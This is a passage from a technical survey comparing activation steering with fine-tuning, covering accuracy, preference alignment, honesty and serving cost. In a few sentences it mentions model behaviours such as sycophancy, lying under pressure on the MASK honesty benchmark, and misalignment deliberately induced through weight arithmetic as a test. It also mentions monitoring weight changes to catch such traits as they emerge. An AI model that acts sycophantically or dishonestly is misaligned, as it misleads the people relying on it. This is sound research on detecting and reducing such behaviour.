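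Adila and colleagues use a looser version, h + W₂·φ(W₁·h), where W₁ reduces the state to a few numbers and W₂ expands them again. In their main tests φ is the identity function, so the edit is linear. They compared it with full SFT, LoRA and ReFT on six tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), finding what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), science questions, two sets of mathematics problems, and nested operations on lists of digits (ListOps). They trained a separate edit for each task. The table gives the average difference from full SFT in percentage points. The last column shows the simplest version, which trains one constant vector per layer and so amounts to training only biases.

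| Model | LoRA | ReFT, all layers | Linear edit | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.1 | −2.8 | within 0.9 | −1.7 |

The linear edit comes close to full SFT on every model while training roughly a tenth as many parameters as LoRA. Adila and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms LoRA, but their table contradicts this. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA did better on all six tasks, by four points on both Winogrande and ListOps. The edit did better on the two models with a billion parameters, where most of its lead came from ListOps.

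Some of those small-model results are close to chance. Winogrande questions have two choices, and Gemma-3-1B scored only 51.4% after full SFT. Llama-3.2-1B's score on the same task varied widely with the rank of the adaptation. LoRA scored 57.0% at rank 8 and 64.3% at rank 16, while the linear edit scored 60.1% at rank 8 and 52.4% at rank 64. Given this variation, a lead of a few points on one task is weak evidence that one method is better.

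The constant vectors do surprisingly well, given that they add the same thing to every token of every question. On Llama-3.1-8B they match full SFT on Winogrande (86.6% against 86.4%). They fall behind on tasks where the model has to compute something, with 39.7% against 44.0% on GSM8K, and 65.3% against 77.1% on ListOps with Qwen3-4B. The linear edit recovers most of the ListOps gap, reaching 74.0%, as one would expect if these tasks need an edit that varies with the content. However, the main tables don't include scores for the models before fine-tuning, so a gap of two points could be a small or a large part of what fine-tuning added.

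ReFT did poorly partly because of how it was set up. Its inventors use a search to choose a few layers, whereas Adila and colleagues applied it at every layer to match their own method. They tested both versions on general instruction following. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions and had a judge compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length.

| Method | Win rate | Standard error |
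|---|---|---|
| Full SFT | 11.5% | 0.5 |
| Nonlinear edit, rank 16 | 11.3% | 0.5 |
| Linear edit, rank 16 | 11.0% | 0.5 |
| ReFT, rank 16, all layers | 11.0% | 0.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10.5% | 0.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 9.6% | 0.4 |
| ReFT, rank 4, four layers | 9.5% | 0.5 |

Here ReFT at all layers scores the same as the linear edit, and the nonlinear edit beats the better LoRA run by 0.8 points, little more than the standard error of the difference, so the top five can fairly be called equal. To their credit, Adila and colleagues tried two learning rates for SFT and LoRA and only one for their own method.

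They also trained the edit by reinforcement learning. The model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights, writes several answers to each GSM8K problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before this training, the model solved 10.2% of the problems. LoRA raised this to 81.5%, and the two versions of the edit raised it to 84.3% and 84.7%, a modest but clear lead. The model was built for mathematical reasoning, so if it fails nine in ten school problems, the cause is probably format or length, much as with Qwen3.5-0.8B before its repair. If so, all the methods mainly had to draw out an ability the model already had.

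Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method differs from earlier ones in both where it edits and how many layers it edits, so their results don't show which difference matters. They also acknowledge that they report little beyond accuracy and the number of trained weights, so they haven't measured the side effects that a steering vector can have on other behaviours.

These trained edits resemble fine-tuning in that they need labelled examples, a loss function and gradients through the whole network. Comparing the two therefore tests whether trainable parameters work better in the weights or in edits to the hidden states. A vector averaged from a few hundred prompts isn't trained this way, and its results against fine-tuning are weaker.

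### RE-Control and Pref-CTRL against preference training

For alignment the natural rivals are PPO and DPO. Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with both, on Vicuna-7B and the HH-RLHF conversations.

| Method | Average reward | Gain over the unedited model | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.05 | 0.15 | 0.807 | 0.567 |
| PPO | 6.09 | 0.20 | 0.815 | 0.559 |
| RE-Control | 6.21 | 0.32 | 0.824 | 0.579 |

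GPT-4 also preferred RE-Control's responses to those of the other two. Taken at face value, these results mean that a small value network beats the standard alignment methods on every measure.

The PPO and DPO baselines were weak, though. Both used rank-8 LoRA on a single model. Kong and colleagues list one configuration for each, whereas they tuned RE-Control's step size and number of updates on validation data. DPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is common for full fine-tuning but usually too low for LoRA, and it trained on each pair about once. PPO's reward was even slightly below that of controlled decoding with a value function (6.11), a method that also leaves the weights unchanged. Since PPO trains directly for a high reward, a well-tuned run should probably have done better. The reward is also a poor measure of DPO, which doesn't use the reward model in training.

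Kong and colleagues call their method "a competitive alternative to fine-tuning methods", though the results in their table support a stronger claim. They also acknowledge that they tested only a single objective.

A later test of the same comparison came out the other way. When Ashrafi and colleagues built Pref-CTRL, which adds preference pairs to the training of RE-Control's value function, they also trained DPO with LoRA and reran RE-Control. On Vicuna-7B and HH-RLHF, all three judges now preferred DPO to RE-Control:

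- 85.1% against 81.9% with the Llama judge
- 89.0% against 85.4% with the DeepSeek judge
- 81.2% against 73.3% with GPT-5.1

But RE-Control had the higher average reward (−5.41 against −5.59, measured with a different reward model). The rerun therefore matches the original result on reward, but not on which responses are better. The judges' assessments deserve more weight because the judges took no part in training either method.

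Pref-CTRL narrows the gap without closing it. The table shows DPO's lead over it in win rate, in percentage points, and in average reward.

| Dataset and model | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | −1.7 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +0.11 |
| SHP, Hermes-3 8B | +3.1 | +2.7 | +4.4 | +0.01 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | +2.2 | +3.4 | +6.6 | −0.30 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3 8B | +1.1 | −5.6 | +2.2 | −0.03 |

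DPO leads in ten of the twelve comparisons. With 1,000 prompts per cell, most of the gaps are within the margin of error of three or four points, but GPT-5.1 put DPO ahead in all four settings. Ashrafi and colleagues mark DPO as a "distant comparison only", because it changes the weights, and consider it remarkable that a method without fine-tuning comes so close. That is reasonable, but their conclusion that Pref-CTRL "matches" DPO slightly overstates the results. They also point out that the step size and number of updates need careful tuning, possibly again for each domain, and that they tested only single-turn prompts.

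The fine-tuned models in this comparison could probably improve too. None of these experiments compares a value-function controller with full fine-tuning by DPO or PPO, with equal tuning of both methods' settings.

### Honesty and other concepts

Fixed vectors have done well against LoRA on at least one narrower goal, honesty. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered seven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights towards honesty. Their test, MASK, takes a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief, then uses a second prompt to pressure it into giving a false answer. The second answer counts as honest if it agrees with the stated belief, whether or not that belief is true.

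Their method spreads the steering over the layers in a bell curve:

α(k) = exp(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²)

With a centre of μ = 16 and a width of σ = 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. The vectors come from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts and involve no training.

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | – | 38.0 |
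| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Góral and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The adapters improved honesty over the unsteered models, but bell-curve steering improved it more. The paper shows this in a chart without giving the adapters' scores.

This victory is narrower than it sounds, because the adapter was trained to reproduce, through the weights, the shift from dishonest to honest hidden states that the steering vectors are made of, rather than to learn from examples of honest answers as in SFT or DPO. The experiment therefore compares a steering vector with a trained copy of its effect, and gives little evidence of how steering would compare with fine-tuning on good answers.

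Steering also benefited from a search over centre and width on a quarter of MASK, and the reported averages cover the whole benchmark, including that quarter. Góral and colleagues caution that they relied on one judge model and mainly on one benchmark. They suggest that steering and LoRA complement each other, but comparing them side by side doesn't show what happens when they are combined in one model.

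In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of ways to bring a chosen concept into a model's answers, prompting did best and fine-tuning came second, both ahead of steering. Adila and colleagues got strong results with vectors trained on the task itself. These findings are mostly compatible if how much an edit has learned from examples matters more than where it acts.

There is also a way to carry the recipe for a steering vector over to the weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes making two small fine-tuned versions of a model, one with the wanted behaviour and one with its opposite. Subtracting their weight changes leaves a direction in the space of weights:

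D = ΔW(wanted) − ΔW(opposite)

Adding a multiple of D to the original weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. Whatever the two versions have in common, such as the topic and format of their training texts, cancels out, as in a difference of means. The researchers used the method to reduce sycophancy and, as a test, to induce misalignment.

The post *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that these directions often generalise further than activation steering. One possible reason is that adding a matrix D to a layer's weights changes its output by D·h, which varies with the hidden state h, while a steering vector adds the same amount whatever the state. The method is less simple than activation steering because it first needs two fine-tuning runs, but it keeps the adjustable strength that an ordinary fine-tuned model lacks.

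The same directions may help with monitoring. The researchers have preliminary evidence that comparing a model's weight changes during training with a known bad direction can reveal a worrying trait as it emerges, before anyone has found a prompt that triggers it.

### Using both

If steering and fine-tuning can each express functions that the other can't, training them together should help. Adila and colleagues tried this by training a LoRA update and an edit to the hidden states at the same time. Naive joint training gained almost nothing, because both parts receive nearly the same error signal early in training and so learn the same correction. At three layers of a Llama model, the 50 main directions of the two updates lined up almost one to one.

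Their remedy forces the two parts apart. If the columns of V span the directions in which LoRA can change the output, the edit keeps only what lies at right angles to them:

W₂ ← (I − VVᵀ)·W₂

For instance, if LoRA writes along (1, 0), an edit that would otherwise write (3, 1) can write only (0, 1). The table compares the result with the naive combination and with a rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more trained weights than the combination.

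| Task and model | LoRA, rank 16 | Naive combination | Combination at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 31.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-3-1B | 23.8% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 38.3% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| BoolQ, Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| BoolQ, Gemma-3-1B | 84.8% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| BoolQ, Qwen3-4B | 91.0% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Winogrande, Llama-3.2-1B | 64.3% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
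| Winogrande, Gemma-3-1B | 51.8% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Winogrande, Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% |

The constraint helps in seven of the nine rows, so the diagnosis of duplicated learning is probably right. The benefit of combining the methods is less certain. Against the larger LoRA, the combination wins five rows by at most 0.6 points, ties one and loses three, one of them by five points. Adila and colleagues claim improvements of up to 3.8 points over either method alone. That figure matches the gap on BoolQ between the combination (88.5%) and a rank-8 LoRA (84.7%). Doubling LoRA's rank gains nearly as much.

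Another way to combine steering and fine-tuning is to steer the model first, then train it to behave the same way without steering. In the honesty experiment, the LoRA adapter was trained to reproduce steered hidden states. Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on text responses that their targeted controller had produced. Both methods build the controller's effect into the model's weights, along with any error in the controller's measurements.

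Developers can also steer a model during fine-tuning and then remove the steering. Anthropic used this method to "vaccinate" models after finding that steering them after training reduced some of their general ability. The company made a vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, and added it while the model trained on data likely to instil that trait. As an idealised example, suppose the data favour hidden states with a value of 3 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 3, and the trait stays. If a steering vector already supplies the 3, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the value returns to 0 when the vector is removed after training. The finished model runs without a controller, so developers can deploy it like any other fine-tuned model. But they have to know before training which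 trait to guard against, and the protection depends on how well the vector represents that trait.

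## Counting the cost of steering and of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does most of its extra computation during training, while most kinds of steering add computation for every token the model writes. Which method needs less computation in total therefore depends on how much text the model will produce. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) divides the overhead of steering into one-time training, set-up for each new concept and extra time per generated token. Memory and engineering effort also matter when comparing the two methods.

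The table compares the resources that the main methods need. They include a feedback controller that corrects the hidden state at each layer with gains computed offline, before the model runs. The memory figures are estimates for a model the size of Llama-7B with two bytes per number, except those for per-prompt optimisation, which were measured on two smaller models.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per generated token | Extra memory | Engineering |
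|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | A few hundred prompts | None if merged into the weights, otherwise one addition per steered layer | 8 KB per layer | Search over strength, layer and token |
| Offline feedback gains | The same prompts, plus a linear model of each layer | One dot product and one addition per layer | 0.5 MB | Choice of target and penalties |
| Barrier correction | Millions of labelled hidden states | A few small networks and a formula | The small networks | Strength tuned for each model |
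| Value function (RE-Control) | One scored response per training prompt | 30 to 200 gradient steps | 67 MB | Step size and number of updates |
| Per-prompt optimisation (MISVO) | None, given a reward | Hundreds of full responses for one answer | 7 to 27 GB more than Best-of-N | Custom sampling code |
| LoRA | Labelled examples or preference pairs, and a training run | None if merged, otherwise two thin matrix products per adapted matrix | 40 MB per adapter at rank 8 | Rank and learning rate; standard tools |
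| Full fine-tuning | The same data and a larger run | None | 14 GB per version | Learning rate; usually several GPUs |

Full fine-tuning takes far more memory than running the finished model. With the usual optimiser, Adam, each weight takes about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For 7 billion weights that is 112 GB, more than the 80 GB on each A100 processor that Kong and colleagues used. LoRA needs the extra bytes only for the small set of weights it adds, so most of the memory goes to the frozen model and the intermediate results of each training step.

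### Where RE-Control's time goes

Kong and colleagues report how many hours each method took to generate responses on HH-RLHF. They do not give the number of prompts, so only the ratios between the methods' times are informative.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Fixed vector | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| RE-Control | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| Controlled decoding, value function | 32.13 | 48.13 |
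| Controlled decoding, reward model | 47.43 | – |

RE-Control adds 42% to Vicuna's time and 188% to Falcon's. A rough count of the work explains most of this. To generate a token, the language model uses each of its weights about once. To update an edit, the controller runs the value network forward for a prediction and backward for a gradient, so it uses each of that network's weights about twice. With n updates per token, the extra work is therefore

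extra share = 2 · n · (weights in the value network) / (weights in the language model)

| Model | Value network | Updates per token | Estimated extra | Measured extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.6 million weights | 30 | 29% | 42% |
| Falcon-7B | 18.6 million weights | 200 | 106% | 188% |

Falcon's value network is smaller because it has two layers instead of three, but Falcon needs almost seven times as many updates. With 30 updates, the estimate for Falcon would be only 16%.

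The measurements are 1.4 to 1.8 times the estimates. Part of the difference is probably the fixed time needed to start each small calculation on the processor, because every update has to wait for the one before it. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), which also steers by repeated gradient steps through a small network, reports 0.08 seconds for one input and 1.23 seconds for a batch of 100. The batch took only 15 times as long as the single input, as one would expect if startup time takes up most of the run for small batches. The timings are also noisy. Falcon's run took 0.11 hours less with a fixed vector than without one, although the vector can't itself make the model faster. The responses may have been shorter.

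Controlled decoding is slow for a different reason. It considers ten candidate tokens at every step and runs a large model on each. It should therefore take at least 11 times as long as plain generation, but it took 54 to 79 times as long. Kong and colleagues describe it as 20 times slower than RE-Control, but their table gives ratios of 25 to 56.

Some of that gap may come from the software. RE-Control processed 30 or 60 prompts at once, while Kong and colleagues ran controlled decoding with another group's code and list no batch size for it. If that code handled one prompt at a time, batching would make it much faster. Adding a short instruction to the prompt raised Vicuna's time from 32 to 47 hours but left Falcon's almost the same, at 48 hours, which suggests that something other than the method affected the timings.

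### A tiny calculation can still take time

Adding a fixed vector requires almost no arithmetic. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) estimates that one added vector in Llama2-7B increases the operations per generated token by 0.000032%. A steering prompt of 100 tokens adds 0.41%, because the model attends to those tokens at every step. The model also has to process the prompt before it starts generating.

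In practice the slowdown is much larger than 0.000032%. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on many requests at once. They tested it on a model with 1.5 billion weights and one A6000 processor, using steering vectors of zeros so that steering could not change the length of the responses. The table gives tokens per second for responses of up to 2,048 tokens.

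| Set-up | One request at a time | Many requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One layer steered | 58.6 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers steered | 56.8 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 52.3 | 6,854 |
| pyreft, all layers | 27.9 | 653 |
| repeng, all layers | 34.7 | 317 |

Steering one layer reduced speed by 14% for a single request and by 4% for a large batch. Steering 27 more layers reduced it only slightly further, so most of the slowdown must come from the surrounding software rather than the additions. With responses of up to 128 tokens, most of the reductions were larger, reaching 34% for a single request with three vectors.

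Xu and colleagues also report a speed-up of 10.8 to 22.3 times over pyreft and repeng, two earlier steering libraries. Most of the speed-up probably comes from vLLM, since the older libraries run on slower software. Estimates of steering time based on research code may therefore be too high, because a method that runs slowly in pyreft may run quickly on an optimized inference server.

A fixed delay also matters less on a large model, which takes longer to generate each token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that Llama-3.3-70B took about 61 milliseconds per token without steering, and that steering one layer changed this by no more than the measurement noise and added 0.3 GB of memory. The test handled one request at a time and did not measure large batches.

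### Feedback without a search at every token

RE-Control is slow because it searches for an edit at every token, not because it uses feedback. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, do most of the calculation in advance. Near a typical hidden state, each layer behaves approximately like multiplication by a matrix, called its Jacobian. Given these matrices, a standard method from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator, computes a gain matrix K for each layer. The gains balance the error at later layers against the size of the edits. When the model runs, the controller adds

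u = (β* − v·z) · K·v

where z is the hidden state, v the feature's direction and β* the desired amount of the feature. Since K and v are fixed, the designer can store the product K·v as one vector per layer, and the controller only has to multiply it by the measured error.

Steering a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each hidden state takes about half a million operations per token, or 0.004% of the operations the model itself performs. The gains are computed beforehand, in time proportional to the number of layers times the cube of the state's length. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 2 trillion operations for this model, about as many as it uses to process 160 tokens. Computing the Jacobians takes longer, but neither step involves training.

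Steering adds little computation at run time only if the controller uses the same gains for every prompt. Skifstad and colleagues justify reusing the gains with their finding that a layer's Jacobians are similar at different hidden states. Where the Jacobians differ, the controller either works with a poor approximation or has to repeat the compute-heavy calculation for the new state.

Barrier correction's running time falls between that of these gains and that of RE-Control. Tran and colleagues' formula added about 11% to Qwen's total time, and most of the work is in preparing the labelled hidden states.

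### The break-even point

A method that is cheap to prepare but expensive to run eventually loses to one with the opposite costs. The point where the totals meet is

break-even tokens = (preparation saved) / (extra cost per generated token)

Kong and colleagues say that RE-Control requires significantly fewer resources than fine-tuning, but they don't report training times. We calculated the comparison with DPO below ourselves, using their settings for Vicuna-7B where they give them. We measure work in token passes. One token pass means running one token through a model with 7 billion weights, which takes about 14 billion operations.

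The other assumptions are:

- An average text has 250 tokens: 150 in the prompt and 100 in the response.
- Each token in DPO training costs three passes: one forward and one backward through the model in training, and one forward through the frozen reference model. The backward pass costs about as much as a forward one because LoRA needs no gradients for the frozen weights.
- The reward model also has 7 billion weights, and training the value network costs three times as much as running it.
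- Each method needs only one training run, and the data already exist.

| Item | Calculation | Token passes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO training | 10,000 steps × 16 pairs × 2 texts × 250 tokens × 3 | 240 million |
| RE-Control: generate responses | 160,000 prompts × 250 tokens | 40 million |
| RE-Control: score them | 160,000 texts × 250 tokens | 40 million |
| RE-Control: train the value network | 16 million states × 100 rounds × 3 × 33.6 million / 7 billion | 23 million |
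| Preparation saved by RE-Control | 240 − 103 | 137 million |

RE-Control was measured to add 42% to the time needed to generate each token, so the break-even point is 137 million / 0.42, or about 330 million tokens. At 100 tokens per response, that is 3.3 million responses. A research project may never produce that many, but a popular chatbot could in a few days.

The saving is small, because an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second would do the extra 137 million passes in about four hours. RE-Control also needs 131 GB of disk space during preparation to store 16 million hidden states.

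The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 330 million tokens |
| Every text fills DPO's limit of 1,024 tokens | 1.5 billion |
| DPO needs five training runs to find good settings | 2.6 billion |
| Generating a token takes five times as long as processing one in training | 35 million |
| Falcon's value network and running cost, with the same DPO run | 80 million |

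A break-even point of a billion tokens would require texts averaging nearly 700 tokens, which seems long for these conversations. The fourth row is realistic because a processor works less efficiently when it generates text one token at a time. RE-Control therefore takes more processor time both to prepare and to use.

The comparison depends most on the number of training runs. Each new learning rate for DPO takes another 240 million passes, while RE-Control can reuse its value network to test a new step size on 1,000 validation prompts. Switching to a new goal also takes less work with RE-Control if the developers kept the old responses. They rescore them and retrain the value network, which takes 63 million passes, whereas DPO needs new preference labels and another full run. Steering with a value function therefore suits goals that change often, and has less of an advantage once a goal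 is settled.

A fixed vector that everyone uses takes less compute to prepare than fine-tuning and, as a bias in the model file, adds practically none when the model runs, so there is no break-even point after which fine-tuning would take less compute overall. A trained edit can also take little compute. *Beyond Steering Vector* cites about 666 trillion operations per concept for one version of ReFT, or five seconds on the same A100.

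### Paying again for every prompt

MISVO requires no training, but it generates N rounds of K responses for every prompt. With 16 rounds of 16 responses and up to 512 tokens each, the model writes as many as 131,072 tokens to deliver one answer. Entesari and colleagues measured the time and peak memory per prompt on one H200 processor:

| Method | LFM2.5 (1.2B) | Gemma3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 256 responses | 24.4 s, 3.7 GB | 79.1 s, 12.2 GB |
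| AISP | 43.3 s, 3.5 GB | 195.7 s, 10.5 GB |
| MISVO | 49.3 s, 10.7 GB | 167.1 s, 38.8 GB |

Best-of-N is fastest partly because it can generate all 256 responses at once. The other two methods generate them in 16 rounds and have to score each round before starting the next, so the user waits for at least 16 responses in succession.

MISVO's memory use comes partly from calculations over the whole vocabulary. Gemma3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so a single table of probabilities for 16 responses of 512 tokens takes 4.3 GB. Entesari and colleagues suggest processing such tables in pieces but have not tested this.

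After about 1,800 prompts on a model with 7 billion weights, MISVO would have used more computation than the same DPO run of 240 million token passes. With the 1,024 responses per prompt that Entesari and colleagues used for their larger models, this would happen after about 460 prompts. MISVO therefore needs far too much computation for ordinary chat, but it could still be worthwhile for a hard programming problem with reliable unit tests, where one correct answer may justify several minutes of computing.

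### Many users with different edits

Merging an edit into the weights adds no computation or memory when the model runs, but only if every user wants the same edit. Servers are fast because they process many users' requests in one batch, with one shared copy of the weights. A separate merged model for each user would give exact results, but requests to different models can't share a batch, and 100 versions of a 7-billion-weight model take 1.4 TB.

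*Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) describes how vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, handle many LoRA adapters. For each layer, the server multiplies the whole batch by the shared matrix once, then sorts the requests by adapter and computes each adapter's small correction separately. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that the corrections can't join the shared multiplication because every user has different matrices.

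The separate corrections become expensive when there are many adapters. *LoRazor* (2026) reports the time per step for a batch of 256 requests:

| Model | 8 adapters | 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 ms | 80.0 ms |

The number of requests is the same in both columns, yet the server takes more than twice as long with 128 adapters. Part of this time is wasted because the existing software reserves rows for all 256 requests for every adapter, even if only two requests use it. Reserving only the rows each adapter needs cut the time spent on LoRA by about 28%. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that placing adapters on machines according to their rank and popularity allowed up to twice the throughput, or up to 50% fewer processors. Measurements of the time and hardware needed to run LoRA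 may therefore become outdated quickly.

Memory is another limit, because adapters share it with the model and with the stored keys and values of every conversation, as *InfiniLoRA* (2026) points out. A hundred rank-8 adapters of the size in the first table take about 4 GB, while a hundred single-layer steering vectors take less than 1 MB.

Steering vectors should also be faster to serve, although no published test compares the two directly at this scale. Walker and Baraniuk show that a server can't merge a different vector for each user into shared weights, so it has to add each user's vector at every token. But it can do this while writing the layer's output, so it reads only one extra vector per user. Their closest measurement is of (IA)³, which multiplies activations by learned vectors, and VeRA, which trains two small vectors per layer. With 64 to 1,024 such adapters on one processor,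 their system handled at least 1.5 times as many requests per second as it did after converting them to LoRA.

The standard programs vLLM and SGLang load LoRA adapters but reject the other kinds that Walker and Baraniuk tested, and they still need an extension to steer individual requests. According to the post on *vLLM Lens*, one such extension, the main difficulty is bookkeeping. vLLM mixes tokens from many users in one pass, so the extension has to find where each request begins and ends, then edit only the rows for the requests being steered. A mistake would apply one customer's steering to another customer's conversation.

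RE-Control is harder to fit into such a server. A batch may contain users with different value networks, each needing dozens of gradient steps before the next token, and the whole batch waits for the slowest. Entesari and colleagues leave integrating MISVO into high-throughput software to future work.

### Access

All these figures apply only if someone can read and edit the hidden states. Companies that run closed models can do this, but their customers usually receive only text. Some providers have let customers add a constant to the logits of chosen tokens, which resembles a fixed edit to the pre-logit state. A provider can also sell fine-tuning without revealing weights or hidden states, by training on the customer's examples and keeping the new weights on its own servers. For most customers of closed models, the practical alternatives to fine-tuning are therefore prompting and Best-of-N,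 which need only text from the model.
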